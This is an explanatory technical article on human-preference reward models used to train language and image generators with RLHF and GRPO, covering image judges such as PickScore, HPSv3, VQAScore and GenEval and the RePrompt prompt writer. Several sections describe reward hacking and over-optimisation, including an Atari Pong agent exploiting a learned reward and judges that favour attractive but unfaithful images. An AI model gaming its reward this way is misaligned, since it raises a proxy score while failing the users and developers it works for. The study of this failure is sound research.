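# Learned human-preference reward models as reinforcement-learning targets for generative models, and how they are gamed

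## Background: from human comparisons to a score that a model can be trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an output, such as an image or a paragraph of text, and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like that output. Developers train it on records of human choices. They then use its scores in place of human judgments to train a second network, which generates the text or images, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned higher rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF and related methods as central to steering large language models towards behaviour that people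 prefer.

Reward models are appealing because they reduce labeling costs. Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new outputs without another human label. But a model fitted to a limited set of human choices makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning exploits those mistakes when doing so raises the score.

### Why people compare outputs

Some goals fit in a formula. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator to produce images with small file sizes, a reward that a program can compute exactly. Nobody has such a program for "a good image" or "a helpful answer". A good picture of two dogs on a beach should show two dogs with plausible legs and be pleasing to look at, and how much each of these counts depends on the prompt and the viewer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement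 Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple reward based on the robot's sensor readings, but the robot may well maximise it without doing what the engineer wanted. Summaries are also hard to score with a formula. ROUGE, a long-standing measure, counts the words that a machine's summary shares with a human one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that training against a model of human choices produced summaries that people judged better than those produced by training against ROUGE.

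Developers rely on human judgement because people can recognise quality that they cannot define. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Picking the better of two outputs is easier. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each a second or two long. On their simulated robotics tasks, a network that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than one that learned to predict scores, but neither had a consistent advantage on Atari games.

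Comparisons are still noisy. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time. For images, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured 65% agreement between annotators in *ImageReward*, where chance would give 50%. No reward model can predict every individual choice when annotators differ this much.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every output a hidden score *r* and assumes that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

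$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

In a reward model a neural network computes *r*. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. For a prompt *x*, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, the loss is

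$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where σ is the logistic function on the right of the first formula. Suppose the network gives image A a score of 1.5 and image B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the person did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction to the network is 2.7 times as strong.

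A ranking supplies many such pairs at once. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields up to 36 pairs. They obtained 136,892 comparisons from 8,878 prompts and trained on them with this same loss. Christiano and colleagues corrected for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

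The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing without other outputs' scores to compare it with. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

### The training loop

The model under training is the policy, written π, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it produces output *y* for prompt *x*. Training repeats four steps:

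1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample one or more outputs for each prompt from the policy.
3. Run the reward model on each output to get its score.
4. Change the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text is scored only when it is complete. Most image generators in this literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Black and colleagues treated each of 50 such steps as a decision and gave the reward for the finished image. In both cases, training requires only a numerical score, so the score can come from a neural network, a program or a chain of several systems.

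Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. The gold reward is the quality people actually want, which normally nobody can observe in full. Developers estimate it by collecting new human judgements, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and used the large model's score as the gold reward.

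Human labels are a proxy too. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and the hired labellers preferred them even to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If they did, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also have rewarded copying.

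### Distance from the starting model

As training changes the policy, its outputs come to differ from the ones the reward model learned on, and the scores deserve less trust. Researchers measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy and a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

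The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. If the starting model produces a photograph half the time and a watercolour half the time for a given prompt, and the trained model produces a watercolour 90% of the time, the divergence over that choice is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

Ziegler and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues after them, subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

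$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. With β at 0.1, an output that has become a hundred times likelier than it was under the reference model loses 0.46 points. The penalty makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a few outputs, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind on which the reward model's scores are valid. *DPOK* (2023) applied the same penalty to image generators, because a model trained purely on the learned reward may overfit to it and lose skills it started with.

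### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most early work updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs an extra network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward, so that the update can favour outputs that score above it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network. GRPO samples a group of *G* outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two sets of language-model weights in memory during training, the policy and the reference, while PPO keeps three.

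Each output receives an advantage, its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In an invented example, four images for one prompt receive rewards of −0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.3. The mean is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

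| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The update makes outputs 1 and 2 less probable and outputs 3 and 4 more probable, with output 4 weighted seven times as heavily as output 3. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, while *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to write prompts for an image generator, sampled four.

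Written for whole outputs, the quantity that GRPO maximises is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here θ is the policy's weights, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of output *i* under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip limits how much one batch can change the policy. With ε at 0.2, the term for output 4 in the example stays at 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 once the output's probability has risen by 20%, so it stops contributing to the gradient. *DeepSeekMath* applies the formula token by token, giving every token in an output the same advantage, and sets β to 0.04. This objective keeps the KL term separate from the reward, so the KL term doesn't change the advantages.

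Some later work omits the KL term. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it when training on mathematics, where a rule-based program checks the answers. A learned reward model can become less accurate as the policy drifts, but this kind of checker does not, so one reason for the penalty does not apply.

GRPO suits reward models in one respect, since both use only comparisons between outputs for the same prompt. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been exactly the same if the four rewards had been 0.593, 0.599, 0.601 and 0.607. When a group's outputs are nearly equal in quality, most of the difference in their scores may be the reward model's error, and GRPO reinforces that error as strongly as it would a real difference in quality.

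### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward by exploiting its errors and lowers the gold reward. Wang and colleagues note that the literature uses these and several related terms almost interchangeably. Plotting both rewards against training time can reveal over-optimisation, but establishing reward hacking requires finding out what the policy is doing to earn its score.

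Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong using a reward model fitted only to comparisons gathered at the start of training, and the model captured only part of the game's aim. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but whose proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy gives 1 point for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward gives 1 and 2. They also proved that, across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random,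 a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in theory, and the practical question is whether training reaches the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking has occurred only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Suppose the gold reward rises from 0 to 1.0 and then falls to 0.4 while the proxy keeps rising. The fall is over-optimisation, but it is not reward hacking under this definition because the model is still better than it was at the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that an exploit may also be present from the beginning, in which case the curves need not show a turning point.

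### From Atari games to images

Learning from human comparisons was an established idea before Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, and changed the style of its prose with 5,000 comparisons. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. The method was extended to images in 2023. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on good-or-bad labels for some 27,000 generated images. They used its scores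 to weight the generator's training images during fine-tuning, and left reinforcement learning for later work. The same year, Xu and colleagues released ImageReward as a general-purpose judge of images, and Black and colleagues and *DPOK* then trained image generators with reinforcement learning.

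## How the automatic judges of images are built, and what each one measures

Researchers use three main kinds of automatic score to judge images for reinforcement learning. A preference score estimates how much people would like the image. An alignment score estimates how well the image matches the meaning of its prompt. A composition score measures whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position.

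The prompt "a photo of a couch below a vase" shows how the automatic judges differ. A picture of a handsome living room with the vase on a side table would please many people and contains both objects, but the vase is not above the couch. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested several open image generators on prompts that specify the relative position of two objects, and the best got 15% right.

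### Preference scores

Most preference scores start from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web to match pictures with text. One of its two encoders turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training moves an image's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from the embeddings of other captions.

Developers turn CLIP into a preference score by fine-tuning it on human choices. For a prompt *x* and an image *y*, the score called PickScore is

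$$s(x,y) = T \, \big(E_{\mathrm{text}}(x) \cdot E_{\mathrm{image}}(y)\big)$$

where the two *E* terms are the embeddings and *T* is a scaling factor that CLIP learns. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned the encoders with a loss that equals the Bradley-Terry loss whenever a person chose one of two images. If the person declared a tie, the target probability was one half. The training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

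The choices came from a web application where a user wrote a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Kirstain and colleagues trained on 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. Unlike hired annotators, these users wanted the pictures for themselves and knew what they had meant by the prompt.

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a network related to CLIP. The text and image features interact within BLIP, and a small network then turns them into a score. Annotators, recruited with help from a data-labelling company, rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the group. BLIP matched people's preferences on 65.1% of test pairs, compared with 63.0% for CLIP after the same training. An eightfold increase in the training set raised BLIP's accuracy by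 only two percentage points.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP on a larger and more varied set of human choices to produce the score HPSv2. They hired 57 people, who made 798,090 choices among 433,760 images from nine generators and a collection of photographs. Under the written instructions, an image ranked higher if it was more attractive and had better fidelity, or if the other was badly distorted or blurred, even when the other matched the prompt more closely. In the instructions' example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears ranks above a malformed, blurry one.

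*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the newest score in this line, replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Its dataset holds 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images, including output from newer generators, 57,759 high-quality photographs, and choices that users of the image service Midjourney made on Discord. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs. The larger network accounts for most of the improvement. Under the same training conditions, CLIP matched people's choices on 63.5% of the new test pairs, a two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 66.3%, and the seven-billion-parameter version on 76.9%.

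HPSv3 also models uncertainty by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score. Training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two images' score distributions. With fixed scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first image is 73%. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the chance drops to about 68%. Modeling uncertainty raised accuracy on the new test pairs by only 0.6 points.

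The judges score images on different scales. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator from 2022, averages about 27 on HPSv2 and −0.24 on HPSv3, and the closely related version 2.1 averages 0.25 on ImageReward. A developer has to rescale scores from different judges before adding them together.

A preference score takes both the text and the picture as input, so for the couch prompt, the vase's position can affect the result. But the human choices behind the score often depended on how good the picture looked. Under the HPSv2 instructions, the handsome living room would outrank a blurred picture with the vase in the right place. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often favours the more attractive image, sometimes even when it is less faithful to the prompt.

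### How often preference scores match human choices

Ma and colleagues compared the scores on four sets of human choices, each from a project that built one of the scores. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets behind HPSv2 and HPSv3. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each score picked the same image as people did. The last row shows how often one person agreed with another, combining figures from Wu, Hao and colleagues and from Kirstain and colleagues.

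| Score | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| One person against another | – | 78.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

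Random guessing scores 50% except on Pick-a-Pic, where Kirstain and colleagues gave half a point when only one side declared a tie, and random answers scored 56.8%. The people in that column were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what a stranger had preferred. A scoring model can predict preferences better than an individual can because it learns the average taste of many people. On HPDv2, one person matched the averaged ranking of several people 85.0% of the time, about the same as HPSv3's rate.

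Some of these results reflect the advantage a score has on test data from the dataset it was trained on. Among the three scores from 2023, PickScore leads on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 leads on HPDv2, but both get about 65% on the later HPDv3. HPSv3 has the same advantage on HPDv3, where it leads.

The aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP that estimates how attractive an image is. *ReNO* (2024), which also used it to measure quality, notes that it never receives the prompt. It still matches 76.8% of the choices in HPDv2, more than ImageReward, which does receive the prompt, so a score can have a high match rate while ignoring what the user asked for.

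The overall rates also average over easy and hard pairs. On HPDv2, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and HPSv2 picked the preferred image in 98.8% of those pairs. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, annotators agreed 65.2% of the time and HPSv2 was right 72.0% of the time. GRPO compares images from a single generator, so its comparisons are also close. Ranking whole generators is much easier. Across 11 generators, HPSv3's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. None of these figures measure accuracy on the artefacts that a generator may produce after training against the score.

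### Alignment scores

The oldest alignment score in wide use is CLIP without any preference training. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it to grade captions of photographs, using a CLIP model that had learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. In the notation of *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), with **c** for the text embedding and **v** for the image embedding, the score is

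$$\mathrm{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0)$$

The cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. A cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. The score can range from 0 to 2.5. Many researchers instead report the cosine itself, sometimes multiplied by 100.

CLIPScore can register that an image contains a couch and a vase, but it is much less reliable at distinguishing "a couch below a vase" from "a vase below a couch", which contain the same words. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) explains that CLIP's text encoder can act like a bag of words, giving nearly the same result for "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

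Lin and colleagues score an image by asking a vision-language model a question about it instead of comparing embeddings. They insert the prompt into a template and give the model the resulting question along with the image: Does this figure show "a photo of a couch below a vase"? Please answer yes or no. VQAScore is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes". The method needs no preference labels. They trained their own model for the task, CLIP-FlanT5, on 665,000 public examples of questions and answers about images.

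The probability a model assigns to "Yes" is more informative than the answer alone. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, answered "Yes" to 80% of one set of questions whose correct answer was "No", but two images that both get a "Yes" can still differ in how probable that answer was.

Earlier methods had a language model break the prompt into several smaller questions. Splitting the prompt works poorly when its parts depend on one another. For a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, the Davidsonian method asked "is the someone talking angrily?" VQAScore did far better than several such methods when Lin and colleagues ran them all with the same vision-language model.

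The hardest test was Winoground. Each item has two images and two captions, often made of the same words in a different order. An item counts towards the group score only if the judge picks the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. A judge that scores at random succeeds on one item in six. The table also shows results for TIFA160, in which people rated how well images matched their prompts. The TIFA160 figure is the percentage of pairs that the judge put in the same order as people did.

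| Judge | Winoground group score | TIFA160 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 7.8 | 54.1 |
| PickScore | 6.8 | 59.4 |
| HPSv2 | 4.0 | 55.2 |
| ImageReward | 12.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4 with vision, asked for a rating | 36.3 | 64.0 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0 | 71.2 |
| Random scores | 16.7 | – |
| People | 85.5 | – |

All three preference scores do worse than chance on Winoground. A judge that ranks the same image first for both captions would fail every item, whereas random errors would not push a score below chance. Fine-tuning on preferences can move a score toward this failure, because a picture's attractiveness doesn't depend on the caption. HPSv2 has the lowest result, and its annotators were told to prioritize looks.

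VQAScore also falls well short of human performance. On the basic Winoground items about spatial relations, which most resemble the couch prompt, its group score was 57.3, compared with 8.5 for CLIPScore. It also doesn't measure beauty, so a dull picture with the vase in the right place can get the top score.

Lin and colleagues also report that VQAScore matched 84% of human choices on Pick-a-Pic, while PickScore matched 70%. They tested only 100 pairs, chosen by hand to exclude noisy labels and explicit content. CLIPScore reached 76% on the same pairs, while another version of CLIP scored 60.8% on the full test set. The selection may have favoured pairs in which people chose an image because it matched the prompt better.

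The simplest approach is to ask a vision-language model to write down a rating. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that these ratings were often the same for every image in a group. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so the generator learns nothing from that group.

PromptEcho avoids written ratings. It gives a frozen vision-language model the image and a fixed request, "Describe this image in detail", and then measures how well the model predicts the original prompt as the description. For a prompt *c* with |*c*| tokens, an image *x* and the request *q*, the reward is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens:

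$$R(x,c) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, q)$$

The score is the negative of the model's original training loss, so the method needs no preference labels or further training. It takes a single pass through the model and always gives the same score for the same image and prompt.

In an invented example, each of the eight words in the couch prompt is one token. After "a photo of a couch", the model gives the word "below" a probability of 0.2 for a correct image and 0.02 for an image with the vase on the side table. If the other seven words are equally probable in both cases, the scores differ by (log 10)/8, or about 0.29. A longer prompt has many more details to check, but each one affects the score less. In a prompt of 250 tokens, the same mistake would change the score by only 0.009.

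Liu and colleagues tested PromptEcho by training Z-Image, an open image generator, with it as the reward. For comparison, they also trained Z-Image on written ratings. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, supplied both rewards. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared images from the trained and untrained generators on 2,000 long captions. Z-Image won 61.5% of the comparisons and lost 34.7% after training on PromptEcho. It won 28.0% and lost 31.3% after training on written ratings. A reward model with eight billion parameters also helped, but less.

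The judge in this test was another vision-language model, and the test captions came from the same source as the training captions, which Qwen3-VL itself had written. PromptEcho may also give a poor signal where the underlying model lacks visual expertise. Liu and colleagues give two examples, fine points of photographic aesthetics and subtle errors in written text.

### Composition scores

A composition score uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a label and a confidence. GenEval, the standard benchmark of this kind, has 553 prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. Because every prompt follows a template, a program knows exactly what to look for. For the couch prompt it works as follows:

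1. Mask2Former, a detector that learned from photographs of 80 kinds of object, searches the image, and the program keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3.
2. The program checks that the list includes a couch and a vase.
3. It compares the centres of the two boxes. The couch's centre must be lower than the vase's by a minimum distance, which depends on the size of the boxes.
4. The image scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

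Suppose the couch's centre is 390 pixels from the top of the picture and the vase's is 180. The couch's centre is 210 pixels lower, so the image passes. If the vase were on a side table, its centre might be at 375 pixels, and the 15-pixel gap would probably be too small to pass.

The test catches the error that CLIPScore tends to miss, but it compares positions only in the plane of the picture. A vase on a windowsill far behind the couch also has the higher centre, so the image can pass although the couch is not underneath the vase. The score also does not measure visual quality, so a crude couch scores 1, the same as a beautiful one, if the detector recognises it.

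To check colour, the program also cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose among candidate colours. Ghosh and colleagues measured the program's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On prompts with two coloured objects, kappa was 0.01 without the cropping and masking and 0.49 with both. Between two people it was 0.65. The detector tends to report extra objects when several of one kind appear, and raising its confidence threshold to 0.9 for counting lifted kappa on that task from 0.37 to 0.65.

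A generator makes four images per prompt, and GenEval averages the results within each task and then across the six tasks. In a study of 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80% agreement after the researchers tuned a pass mark for each task, but it was 22 points behind GenEval on counting. GenEval's detector was stricter than people, and IF-XL, the best generator in the original test, scored 0.61 on GenEval and 0.72 with human annotators.

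Most known errors come from the detector. It can merge overlapping objects of the same kind, and it does badly on clip art because it was trained mainly on photographs. It can count people but not the fingers on a hand. Detectors such as Grounding DINO take the object's name as text, so they are not limited to a fixed list of categories, but they still only locate objects.

GenEval scores have risen a lot since 2023. *RAISE* (2026), which checks and refines images without retraining the generator, scored 0.94. In the original study, the detector disagreed with people on 17% of images, which is more than the 6% of the score left to gain. That study used older generators, so the error rate may have changed, but small gains near the top could come from the detector's mistakes as easily as from better images.

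A pass-or-fail score has the same problem as written ratings when used as a training reward. If a generator gets a position prompt right 15% of the time, all four images in a group of four independent images will fail 52% of the time (0.85⁴). Every reward in such a group is zero, so the generator learns nothing from it.

### Judges that answer several questions or write a score

Some newer judges fine-tune a vision-language model on human labels. Liu and colleagues describe VisionReward, from 2024, as a model that answers detailed yes-or-no questions about an image. Learned weights then combine the probabilities of the answers into one score. UnifiedReward and RewardDance, both from 2025, produce their evaluations by predicting text. Other judges compare two images directly or apply a written rubric.

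Separate questions make a score easier to inspect. A developer could see that the living room image scored high on sharpness and low on the position of the vase. But when the weighted sum is the reward, a gain in sharpness can still make up for a misplaced vase.

### When more detail lowers the score

A short prompt usually leaves most of the picture open, and a good image fills in the rest. Ba, Zhang and colleagues found in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025) that scores built on CLIP and BLIP can fall when an image adds such detail. They had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

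| Score | Images from short prompts | Images from detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP image-text matching | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, is the only one of the six that rose. Ba and colleagues explain the falls with an approximation. Let *S* be the information that the image and the text share, *D* the extra visual information in the image, and *I* the information in the text. Then

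$$\mathrm{CLIP\ score} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{I\,(S + D)}}$$

With *I* = 10, *S* = 8 and *D* = 8, the score is 8/√160, or 0.63. Suppose a richer image shows slightly more of what the prompt asks for, raising *S* to 9, but its extra detail raises *D* to 18. The score drops to 9/√270, or 0.55. The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, since CLIP does not compute these quantities, but it fits the pattern in the table. It may also help explain why unmodified CLIP scored slightly below chance on HPDv3, which has newer generators and high-quality photographs.

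A prompt writer is a language model that expands a user's short prompt before an image generator receives it. If the reward compares the image with the user's original words, a CLIP-based score may penalise useful detail that the prompt writer added.

The evidence is weaker for HPSv2 and PickScore, whose falls are tiny. In a separate test, Ba and colleagues compared images from detailed prompts with images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred. PickScore ranked the detailed image higher in 75.4% of pairs, HPSv2 in 71.6%, ImageReward in 58.0% and CLIP in 52.8%. This test does not isolate the effect of detail, because the researchers assigned the detailed images the top rank by design and those images also came from newer generators.

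Their remedy combines two models. One learns to give the maximum score once an image contains what the text describes, and the other rates the image without using the prompt. Together they ranked the detailed image first in every test pair, but the training labels had also ranked it first. On pairs that Pick-a-Pic users had judged, the combination agreed with the users 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore. But the combination did better as a training target. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the generator trained on the new scores to the one trained on PickScore 71.4% of the time.

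## Training a language model to write image prompts from image scores

RePrompt is a language model that writes image prompts and was trained largely on the scores of the images generated from them. Wu and colleagues at Xiamen University, Microsoft and the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The RePrompt paper compares two rewrites of the prompt "a photo of a couch below a vase". The one by DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that also expands prompts, asks for a cosy couch "placed below an elegant vase", with soft lighting and a warm atmosphere. This adds mood but doesn't explain how a vase could be above a couch. RePrompt first writes notes that include the idea of putting the vase on a shelf. It then writes a prompt for a living room with a couch against the wall, a floating wooden shelf above it, and the vase on the shelf.

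### The training loop

The writer is Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters. The image generator is FLUX.1-dev, whose weights never change. Each user prompt goes through four steps:

1. The writer produces four outputs. Each contains a reasoning trace, which is a passage of working notes, followed by a new prompt.
2. FLUX.1-dev draws one image of 512 by 512 pixels from each new prompt. It does not receive the reasoning trace.
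3. Two models score each image against the user's original prompt, and simple rules check the format and length of the writer's text.
4. GRPO updates the writer's weights and nothing else.

GRPO treats the reasoning trace and the prompt as a single output. If a plan with a shelf leads to a high-scoring image, both the plan and the final wording become more likely. Nobody grades the reasoning during this stage. No gradient passes from the image back to the words, so the score is the only information the language model receives about the image.

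Wu and colleagues' equations treat the image as a fixed function of the prompt, but the same prompt gives different images unless the starting noise is also the same. With one image per prompt, part of the difference in scores within a group of four may come from the noise, and the update would then reinforce wording that did not cause the higher score.

The reinforcement learning took only about six hours on eight A100 GPUs. It made three passes over 1,000 prompts, with four outputs per prompt in each pass, for a total of 12,000 images. The clipping range was 0.2 and the KL coefficient was 0.04.

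### The reward

The total reward has a visual part and two checks on the text:

$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R_{\mathrm{visual}} + R_{\mathrm{format}} + R_{\mathrm{length}}$$

$$R_{\mathrm{visual}} = 0.5\,R_{\mathrm{ImageReward}} + 0.5\,R_{\mathrm{GPT\text{-}4V}}$$

ImageReward supplies the preference score. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model from 2023, rates how well the image matches the prompt and how good it looks. The format term is +1 if the reasoning and the prompt each appear between the right markers and −1 otherwise. The length term is +1 if the new prompt has between 15 and 77 tokens and −1 otherwise, because some image generators accept only short prompts. Wu and colleagues rescale the components to unit variance before adding them.

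The two image scores can differ. In the paper's illustration, one picture for "a photo of a hot dog and a suitcase" gets 0.3 from ImageReward because the suitcase is too small, and 0.7 from GPT-4V because both objects are there. The visual reward is then 0.5.

The text checks can outweigh the visual reward. In an invented example, four images earn visual rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and all four outputs have the right format. The table shows the advantages with and without a length violation, leaving out the rescaling.

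| Output | Visual reward | Advantage if every prompt has a valid length | Advantage if prompt 4 has 90 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.34 | −1.70 |

If prompt 4 is too long, GRPO makes the output with the best picture less likely and the one with the worst slightly more likely. Once the writer reliably passes both checks, all four outputs receive the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, so only the pictures affect training from then on.

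The paper's abstract lists human preference, semantic alignment and visual composition as qualities that the reward models assess. The formula contains only two scores that depend on the image, with no object detector and no separate test of number, colour or position. Composition can still affect both scores, since GPT-4V may give a lower rating when the vase is on a side table, and the annotators behind ImageReward rated how well images matched their prompts. The training prompts also ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, so mistakes in composition are probably a common reason why one image in a group scores lower than another.

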